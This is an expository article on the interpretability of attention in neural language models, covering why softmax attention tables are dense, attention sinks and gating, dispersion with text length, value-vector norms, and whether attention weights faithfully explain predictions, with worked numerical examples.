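# Why dense attention alignments are hard to interpret, and how faithfully attention explains a model's predictions

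## Attention weights and what they would have to do to explain a prediction

Attention is a component of neural networks that lets a model combine information from many places in a text. At each step, it assigns a non-negative number, called an attention weight, to every position it can draw on. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each position counts in an average that later parts of the network use. A table of these weights links words to words and looks like an account of why the model produced its output. Many researchers have read it that way. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the debate that followed, cites examples from 2015 onwards.

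In *Rationalizing Text Matching*, Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020) raised two objections to this reading. The paper is about text matching, the task of comparing two documents, for instance to find out whether two posts on a technical forum describe the same problem. First, attention tables are rarely sparse. Most of their entries are above zero, so a person faces too many links to see how they lead to the prediction. Second, most attention layers feed into heavily nonlinear layers, so "it is difficult to truly attribute the model's predictions to the alignment". They concluded that attention-based models lack fidelity. They also called it debatable whether attention scores are explanations at all, citing Jain and Wallace (2019) and the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter.

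Density and attribution are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. An attention table with three entries is easy to read, but it may still have little to do with the output if the layers above it scramble their inputs. If a table with 600 entries fed directly into a sum, a computer could calculate each entry's contribution, but there would be too many contributions to take in at a glance.

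### From scores to weights

The usual terms for describing attention come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The position receiving information has a query vector. Each position it can draw information from has a key vector, which the network compares with the query to get a score, and a value vector, which holds what that position can contribute.

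A model might compare a sentence containing "sunny" with another containing "thunder", "lightning" and "room". The query is the vector for "sunny", and comparing it with the other three words might give scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The powers are about 3.32, 2.23 and 1.11, and their total is about 6.65, so the weights are about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

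The network then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum would be about (0.67, 0.50). This sum, called the attention output, is all that this step passes from the three words to later layers, which don't receive the weights themselves.

Vaswani and colleagues write the operation, for many queries at once, as

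Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and dividing by √d_k keeps scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Their transformer runs eight such computations, called attention heads, side by side. It has six encoder layers with one attention step each and six decoder layers with two, so translating a single sentence produces 144 tables of weights. Anyone who wants to look at "the" attention table has to pick one or average several.

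### Tables that link two texts

One query gives one row of weights. With n words or sentences in one text and m in the other, the rows form an n by m table, an alignment. Add a second query word, "outside", with scores of 0, 0 and 1 against the same three words, and the table has six entries:

| | thunder | lightning | room |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| outside | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

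Softmax was applied to each row, so each row adds up to 1 but the columns do not. Applying it to each column of the same scores would give "sunny" and "thunder" a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.50.

In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) present a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Swanson and colleagues later used it as their attention baseline. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which thunder and lightning keep a man called Bob awake. They argue that aligning "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to see that "It is sunny outside" contradicts this sentence. The model computes a score for each pair of words and normalises the scores by row and by column, which gives every word in either sentence a blended counterpart from the other. One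 neural network then compares each word with its counterpart, and another uses the summed comparisons to pick the label. So even in a model designed around alignment, two nonlinear networks separate the alignment scores from the prediction.

People first read such tables as correspondences between words in machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, so that it no longer had to encode the whole sentence in a single vector. They called the scoring part an alignment model and treated each weight as the probability that a given word of the translation came from a given source word. They plotted four of the tables in greyscale. Most of the strong weights lay along the diagonal, since English and French largely share a word order.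 Where the order differs, the strong weights moved off the diagonal. In the translation of "European Economic Area", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weight for each following word of the French phrase fell one English word further back.

The plots are persuasive, but they were nearly all the evidence for this interpretation. Vaswani and colleagues similarly pointed to examples in an appendix when they mentioned more interpretable models as a side benefit of self-attention (attention among the positions of one text). Later measurements gave this interpretation less support. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, quotes a 2017 finding by Koehn and Knowles that attention "may in fact dramatically diverge" from word alignment.

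*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) raises a logical difficulty too. A translation network computes its attention weights before it selects the next word. If two next words are possible, and each translates a different source word, the weights are the same for both, so they cannot explain why the model produced one rather than the other.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

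Bahdanau and colleagues showed that their tables agree with a bilingual reader's intuition, but that is separate from whether the tables describe what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Swanson and colleagues use both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the second property. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

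They also argue that neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it measures faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

An attention table can also look wrong and still hold information about the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a transformer to translate German into English and compared its weights with human word alignments. In the best layer, 60.6% of the errors came from weight placed on the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark. But the marker's value vector had a length of almost zero, so weight placed there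 adds almost no information from the German sentence, and the model relies on the English it has already produced. For example, it hardly needs the German to produce "gentlemen" after "ladies and". The table is therefore a poor guide to which words correspond, but it shows fairly well how much the source sentence counted. Readers need the lengths of the value vectors to see this, because the weights alone would lead them to conclude that the model got "gentlemen" from a full stop.

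Jacovi and Goldberg concede that "reasoning process" is a vague standard for an explanation to match. They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so they call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. More recent work has looked for definitions that researchers can test directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covers language models' written explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps the older pair of terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. Sun still lists attention weights among the ways to score input words,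 and describes explanations that score pairs of words in a matrix, the same shape as an alignment.

### Three requirements on an alignment

Swanson and colleagues turn these general ideas into requirements that a table must meet. They drew partly on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018). *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* proposes three requirements for explanations: explicitness, faithfulness and stability, where stability means that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Swanson and colleagues replace stability with sparsity.

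An alignment is explicit if it is an observable and understandable component of the model. The alignment is an n × m matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j gives the degree to which span i of one text aligns with span j of the other. Attention easily meets the explicitness requirement, since anyone can print the matrix.

Sparsity means that very few entries are above zero. Computers leave tiny values where a zero should be, so Swanson and colleagues count an entry as active only if it exceeds 0.01/(n × m). For the two-by-three table above, the threshold is about 0.002, and all six entries are active. On a collection of news articles averaging 31 sentences each, their attention baseline had an average of 637 active sentence pairs per prediction, which is a lot for a person to read.

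In their account, faithfulness has two parts. The selected spans and their alignment must be sufficient, meaning that the model can predict accurately from them alone. The output must also be easy to attribute to the alignment, meaning that the prediction can easily be divided into shares, each credited to a link. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explain that a linear model makes this easy because each input feature adds its own term to the result and the terms do not interact.

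In the three-word example, suppose the readout, the part of the model that turns the attention output into a prediction, multiplies the two entries of (0.67, 0.50) by 2 and −1 and adds them, giving 0.84 in these rounded figures. Then "thunder" contributes 1.00, "lightning" −0.33 and "room" 0.17, and these contributions add up exactly to the result. The weights alone still don't explain the result, because "lightning" has twice the weight of "room" but lowers the total. If a nonlinear network replaces the sum, this arithmetic no longer gives each word's contribution. Swanson and colleagues therefore restrict their own model, which computes its alignments by optimal transport, to an output that is either a linear function of the alignment or a shallow network on top of it. The second option is a compromise, because the shallow network is also nonlinear.

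### Testing by removal

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave sufficiency a formula, along with a counterpart, comprehensiveness. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Both measures start from a rationale, a selected part of the input offered as grounds for the prediction, and both track the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

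comprehensiveness = probability on the full input − probability with the rationale removed

sufficiency = probability on the full input − probability on the rationale alone

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. Both are good scores, although the name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the rationale suffices. Attention ranks words but does not select a definite set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the drops in probability. Swanson and colleagues use a blunter test of sufficiency. They hide everything outside the active alignments and count how often the model still gives the correct answer, whereas DeYoung and colleagues measure how much the probability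 of the model's original prediction changes.

In one ERASER result, attention scored well on plausibility but not on faithfulness. For a recurrent network on Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials, attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages people had marked, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But removing the words with the highest weights had almost no effect, with an average drop of −0.002, compared with −0.001 for words removed in random order. Ranking words by gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector) produced a larger drop of 0.046 but hardly matched the human passages. The network was poor at the task, with an F1 score of 0.429 out of 1, so it may not have relied much on any of the words. On film reviews, where a much better model scored 0.970, attention was informative but less so than LIME, a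 method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Removing the words that attention ranked highest produced a drop of 0.129, compared with 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random removal.

Removal tests can mislead because a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the drop reflects the damage to the text rather than the importance of the missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training its model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so that an input with words masked out resembles its training data. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are less reliable for models without such training.

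### The chain from words to prediction

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, write out the whole route from input to output for a simple text classifier. In general form it runs:

words → hidden states → attention weights → attention output → later layers → prediction

The network first maps each word to a vector. An encoder turns these vectors into hidden states, one per position, which usually depend on the surrounding words as well. A softmax over the hidden states' scores gives each hidden state hᵢ a weight aᵢ. The attention output is the weighted sum c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₜhₜ, so the hidden states also serve as the value vectors. In this classifier, a linear layer and a softmax then turn c into class probabilities. A transformer repeats the attention step over many layers,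 each with a nonlinear feed-forward network after it.

Treating a word's attention weight as the reason for a prediction works only if two conditions hold. The hidden state at that word's position must still represent the word, and the layers after the weighted sum must preserve each position's contribution in proportion to its weight. The first condition is doubtful because, even in the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, every hidden state already contained information about the whole sentence.

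## Why softmax attention is dense

Swanson, Yu and Lei's first objection, that attention tables are rarely sparse, follows from the arithmetic of softmax. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every position with such a score gets a positive weight. A weight can be exactly zero only if the score is minus infinity, as Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Transformers use this exception to exclude positions. GPT-2, an early language model that predicts text from left to right, sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every permitted pair still has a positive weight.

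### Temperature

The usual way to sharpen softmax is to divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before taking exponentials. With a temperature of 0.1, the scores of "thunder", "lightning" and "room" for the query "sunny" go from 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 to 12, 8 and 1. Their weights go from 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.00002, so the third is tiny but not zero. At a temperature of 0.01, the third weight would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers would round to zero, although the exact softmax value is still positive.

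A low temperature doesn't guarantee a sparse table in a trained network either, because training can make the scores more alike, which undoes the sharpening. When Swanson and colleagues lowered the temperature of their attention baseline to 0.01, the number of active sentence pairs per comparison of news articles fell only from 637 to 594. If each row of the table adds up to 1 and both articles have 31 sentences, an entry can stay active at that temperature only if its score is within about 0.11 of the highest in its row, so most of the scores must have been nearly equal. On forum posts, which average fewer than four sentences, the same temperature cut the active pairs from 23 to 8, but the share of searches with a correct top result fell from 88.0% to 83.5%.

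A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest score. Large transformers tend not to train well that way, according to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024). Switching to zero after training is also risky, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item and the network then gets nothing from the others.

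### The effect of length

Longer texts make attention harder to concentrate. Suppose that a row has n positions and that its scores differ by at most D. The largest possible weight occurs when one score is at the top of the range and all the others are D below it. The exponential of the top score is then e^D times each of the others, so

largest possible weight = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

With D = 5, e^D is about 148. The ceiling is 0.94 for 10 positions, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000.

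Veličković and colleagues call this effect dispersion. They proved that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. They also proved that the scores stay within such bounds in any softmax transformer with a finite vocabulary, so attention disperses in every head that attends to the whole text once the text is long enough.

They then tested a small network with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head put nearly all its weight on the right item. As they kept doubling the size of the sets, the weights became more even.

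The text length at which dispersion matters in practice depends on D, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to two of Google's open language models and found an average gap of 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With a gap of 5.69, a head can put no more than about 0.07 of its weight on any one token in that file. But one head in Gemma 2B had a gap of 14.78, which could let it keep half its weight on a single token in a text of over two million tokens. Dispersion therefore limits every head, but many heads can be sharp at the lengths people actually use.

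*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that for softmax to keep a fixed share of its weight on a few tokens, the gap in scores has to grow with the logarithm of n, the number of tokens. Keeping half the weight on one token takes a gap of at least 6.9 with 1,000 tokens and 13.8 with a million. One way to keep the weight from dispersing is to apply softmax to only the k highest scores. *DashAttention* (2026) shows that this works because at most k positions ever share the weight. Another way is to replace softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which can output exact zeros.

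### Measuring density

Since nearly every permitted entry is positive, counting the non-zero ones tells a reader very little. A common alternative is entropy, which for weights a₁ to aₙ is

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + aₙ ln aₙ)

Entropy is zero when one position has all the weight and highest, at ln n, when all n weights are equal. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of items, which is how many equally weighted positions would have the same entropy. The row for "sunny" has an entropy of 1.01 and an effective number of 2.75 out of 3. At a temperature of 0.1, the effective number falls to 1.09. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers can divide entropy by its maximum, as Meister and colleagues do when they measure how widely influence is spread over the input words. The entropy of 1.01 for "sunny" then becomes 0.92.

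The simplest measure is the number of weights above a threshold, but this count depends heavily on the threshold. For example, if a row has one weight of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.001, a threshold of 0.01 gives one active link and a threshold of 0.0005 gives 501. The effective number for the same row is about 45.

Swanson and colleagues chose a lenient threshold, 0.01/(n × m). In a table with 31 sentences on each side and rows that add up to 1, every entry counts as active if the scores in each row differ by less than about 8, which is wider than the average gap in either Gemma model. A high count under this rule means that few weights are close to zero, not that hundreds of links each carried a substantial share.

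Attention entropy varies a lot between layers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured it on encyclopaedia texts of up to 512 tokens. In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model, average entropy fell from 3.91 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 50 and about 2 positions. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.91 in layer 3 to 2.25 in layer 8, then fell to 1.02 in layer 14. So some layers are fairly close to sparse, at least by this measure.

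The whole set of tables is still far too big to read. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text produces 144 tables. A text of 64 tokens has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 permitted pairs per table, or 299,520 weights in total. Reading one weight per second without a break would take about three and a half days. A text of 512 tokens has 18.9 million weights.

### Attention sinks

Low entropy leaves the reader of an attention table only a few large weights to look at, but in many transformer heads the large weight falls on the first token whatever the text is about. Researchers call a token that collects weight like this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. They add that work from 2019 had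 already described the pattern as "null attention" or as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Punctuation can also act as a sink, as the final full stop did in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's German–English translation model.

Entropy can't distinguish a sink from an informative link, because it ignores where the weight falls. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) therefore measures sinks by column, averaging the weight each token receives from all queries. A token with a very high average counts as a sink.

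Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested what attracts the weight. They cut 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code to 40 tokens each. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a sample gave the first position an average weight of 0.563, compared with about 0.03 for an even spread. When the researchers blanked out the first token's vector, the average was still 0.561. When they replaced the vector that encodes the first position with the one for the second, it fell to 0.017. The sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. So a thick line from "lightning" to an opening "The" in a plot of GPT-2's attention is not evidence that "The" mattered.

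Training may teach a head to attend to the opening marker because the weights in a row must add up to 1 even when no position holds anything the head can use. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so putting the weight on the marker effectively switches the head off.

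*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) puts this into a formula. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, then

attention output ≈ (1 − sink weight) × weighted average of the other value vectors

When a sink has a weight of 0.9, the other tokens contribute a tenth of what they would without it. The sink's weight therefore indicates how active the head was, though not which words mattered. Readers lose that information if they delete the sink's column and rescale the rest. A row of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and a head that did almost nothing would appear to have a strong preference.

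Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax model to form an attention sink, a token that receives most of the weight regardless of its content. In the proof, the task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. A one-layer softmax network that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the opening token wherever there is no trigger. The network needs the contents of the value vectors to compute the average at the trigger, so it can't output zero elsewhere by making them all zero. Only the opening token has no varying content, so the network can put the weight there and still output zero.

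Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the same task with no weight on the opening token if it replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not force the weights to add up to 1. This is good evidence that the fixed total causes the sink, at least when a head needs an "off" state. For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

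Barbero and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. Attention averages tokens together, and repeated averaging over many layers can make their vectors too alike to be useful. Sinks slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's other token representations if they had removed the opening marker. The first token suits this role in left-to-right models because it attends only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that later tokens therefore never alter it.

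Sinks sometimes carry information, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink held structured information about the whole input and influenced the output.

### Removing sinks with gates

If sinks are a way of switching heads off, a head with its own off switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch. They multiplied each head's attention output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. They also tried weaker gates:

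| Gate on the attention output | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row still depends on the input and differs between heads, but it can't close, and the sink stays almost as strong as before.

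Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next already uses the method, and Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does too. But when Rizwan and colleagues experimented with models of about one million parameters, gating did not reproduce the published effect. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Models that small are weak evidence about large ones, but the result suggests that the sink depends on what a network learns to do as well as on how softmax works.

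Another remedy gives softmax an extra learned entry that corresponds to no token and can absorb excess attention weight. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried this and dropped it, partly because the first token remained the main sink in several heads.

Gating makes the tables less misleading but not sparse, because softmax still gives every permitted token a positive weight. The weight that used to go to the first token now goes to the others. The tables also leave out the gate values, which averaged 0.116 in the model of Qiu and colleagues, so a link with a large weight may belong to a head whose output the gate has reduced to almost nothing.

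### Too many links, and small weights that add up

People who complain that attention is dense may mean that a table has too many links for a person to read. Software can fix that by showing only the ten largest weights, for example, or by hiding everything below a threshold. They may instead mean that the small weights may together affect the prediction, in which case hiding them gives a false account of it.

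The row with one weight of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.001 shows how this can happen. Suppose that the readout adds up the contributions, and that the value is 1 at the heavy position and −1.2 at each of the others. The heavy position contributes 0.5 and the light ones contribute −0.6 in total, so the result is −0.1. A display of the largest weight would show a single strong link pushing the result up, even though the result is negative. If the light positions had values of 1.2 and −1.2 at random, they would mostly cancel out, typically contributing about ±0.03, and hiding them would do little harm. The weights are identical in the two cases, so a reader can't tell from the table alone whether the small ones are safe to ignore.

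Swanson and colleagues have some evidence that small attention weights aren't always safe to ignore. On e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, their attention baseline was right 82.1% of the time with all its weights and 76.3% with only the active ones. Part of that drop may come from damage to the text, since the test left the model only 37.9% of the words. Small weights also don't have to matter in every network, since researchers have trained some language models to keep their performance with over 99% of the attention links removed.

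## What a single attention weight refers to

Even when a table is sparse enough for a reader to follow every link, the meaning of a link isn't obvious. A weight of 0.5 on "thunder" applies to a hidden state that already contains information from other words, and it multiplies a value vector that may be long or short. The weight therefore isn't a reliable measure of the word's importance, though people tend to read it that way. In longer texts, very different weights could also have produced the same attention output.

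### How much of a word is left in its hidden state

Only the first layer of a transformer applies attention to vectors that stand for single words. Later layers apply it to hidden states, in which earlier layers have blended positions together. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much blending occurs in BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google in which every position can draw on the whole text. They used 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens.

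In one test, they checked whether a hidden state still identifies its own token. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into the input vectors at the same positions, then checked whether the input vector in the text closest to the map's output was the right one. In the last layer, it was right for 93% of tokens.

They also used gradients to measure how strongly each input token influences a hidden state. They divided the length of each token's gradient by the total for all tokens, so the shares add up to 1.

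| After layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Hidden states in which another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would account for 1.7% of a word's final hidden state. The word itself still contributes about six times that much, but almost 90% of the measured influence comes from other tokens. Most of that influence is local, with the nearest neighbours contributing the most at every depth, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers. A large weight on "thunder" in layer 10 is therefore a weight on "thunder" together with much of the surrounding text.

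The two results are compatible, because even a small trace of the original word can be distinctive enough to identify it. The trace also changes form with depth. When Brunner and colleagues applied a map trained on the first layer to the last two layers, it identified fewer than 70% of tokens.

The shares are not literal proportions of content, because a gradient describes the response to a very small change, and its length doesn't show whether two influences reinforce each other or cancel. Still, the result undermines the common practice of summarising attention by adding up the weights a position receives over all layers. The position holds a different mixture of words in each layer, so the total can't be attributed to any one word.

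### Tying hidden states back to words

Recurrent networks also mix information from different words. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied text classifiers made of a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions), an attention step and a linear readout. Training optimizes only for the correct label and doesn't encourage the network to keep each word's information at that word's position, so evidence for the label can spread to every hidden state.

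The linear readout makes it easy to see what this does to the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the readout can move inside the sum:

W(a₁h₁ + … + aₜhₜ) + b = a₁(Wh₁ + b) + … + aₜ(Whₜ + b)

Each bracket on the right is the score the classifier would give if all the attention fell on that position. If the brackets for a four-word review are 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, any set of weights gives a score between 2.9 and 3.1, so which word has the largest weight makes almost no difference to the score.

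Tutek and Šnajder found a similar result in ordinary trained models. On AG News, where the task was to tell world news from business news, a single position gave an average probability of 0.887 when the model's prediction was correct. So most hidden states could have classified the article almost on their own, including those at words unrelated to the topic.

They tried several ways of keeping hidden states close to their words. The simplest were appending the word's vector to the hidden state or adding the two together. Another was a tying penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the squared distance between a hidden state and its word's vector. They also trained the network on a second task, guessing masked input words, where each word had a 15% chance of being selected.

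To see whether the weights now mattered more, they shuffled the trained weights among the positions and measured the fall in F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100). These are the results for additive attention, the scoring method that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Word vector joined on | Tying penalty | Masked-word task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
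| World or business news | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

The tying penalty made all these models more sensitive to shuffling, and it lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points when the weights were left unchanged. On AG News, it also lowered the average probability from a single position from 0.887 to 0.615, much closer to the 0.5 of an undecided prediction.

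Appending the word's vector to the hidden state mostly failed, even though it guarantees that the hidden state contains the word. Adding the vector to the hidden state instead gave similar scores, yet it raised an estimate of the information that hidden states share with their words on SST from 2.32 to 5.06. The tying penalty raised the estimate slightly less, to 4.87. Appending probably failed because the rest of the hidden state can still carry evidence from other words, which the readout can keep using. For a weight to refer to a word, the hidden state has to retain that word and exclude others.

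Sensitivity to shuffling shows that the weights affect the output, but not that large weights fall on the words that matter. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not sufficient, and that a proper test needs texts in which people have marked the relevant words. The gains were also uneven. With dot-product attention, which transformers use, the masked-word task made the SST model slightly less sensitive than the ordinary one.

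Depth may make the problem worse. In preliminary runs with three-layer versions of the ordinary network, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.7 points on SST and 0.1 on AG News. Brunner and colleagues found heavy mixing in BERT even though its training already includes a masked-word task, which suggests the same for transformers. An encoder that processes each word separately can't spread evidence between words. This difference became important in the dispute over attention as explanation.

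### The length of the value vector

Even if each hidden state stood for exactly one word, that word's contribution to the attention output would depend on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the output, while a weight of 1.0 on a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 1. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) give this example in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*. They found that many tokens in GPT-2 receive very small weights but have such long value vectors that they can dominate the sum.

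Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that includes both factors. They write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = aᵢ₁f(x₁) + aᵢ₂f(x₂) + … + aᵢₙf(xₙ)

where xⱼ is the hidden state at position j and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the size of a hidden state. Instead of the weight aᵢⱼ, they report ‖aᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖, the length of the vector that position j actually adds. To combine several heads, they add up a position's vectors from all the heads before measuring the length, because contributions from different heads can partly cancel.

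In the earlier example, "thunder", "lightning" and "room" had weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 and value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the output matrix leaves these vectors unchanged, the words add vectors of length 0.50, 0.33 and 0.24 to the output. "Room" has about half the weight of "lightning", but the vector it adds is nearly three quarters as long because its value vector is longer.

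Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same attention weight could produce a weighted vector about 13 times as long at one position as at another.

The measure changed how researchers interpreted BERT's attention to separators, the special tokens that mark the end of each passage in its input. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that the separator receives large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, so they suggested that attention to the separator does nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the more weight the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, so weight and length largely cancelled out. The rank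 correlation between the two was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the token that opens the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

In BERT, common words contribute less than rare ones, mainly because their vectors are shorter. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight. When they excluded special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. A plot of the weights alone would therefore make words such as "the" look about as influential as rarer words.

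The measure also gave more sensible alignments in translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English transformer and matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight, then with the one that added the longest vector. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments fell from 29.8% with weights to 25.0% with vector lengths. In a version with eight heads instead of four, it fell from 38.7% to 26.3%. Much of the gain came from the end-of-sentence marker, which has large weights but short vectors, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà also described. Agreement with human alignments is evidence that the measure is plausible, but the case for its faithfulness rests on the formula, because it gives the lengths of the exact vectors that the head adds up.

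The length of a contribution still doesn't show its direction. If two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and their value vectors are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), both contributions have a length of 2, but they cancel and the attention output is zero. Length also doesn't show whether a contribution raises or lowers the final score. With the readout from the earlier example, "lightning" lowered the score although its contribution was the second longest.

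Direction also complicates the account of attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's in the same head, which fits the idea that a sink switches the head off, but it also pointed slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors.

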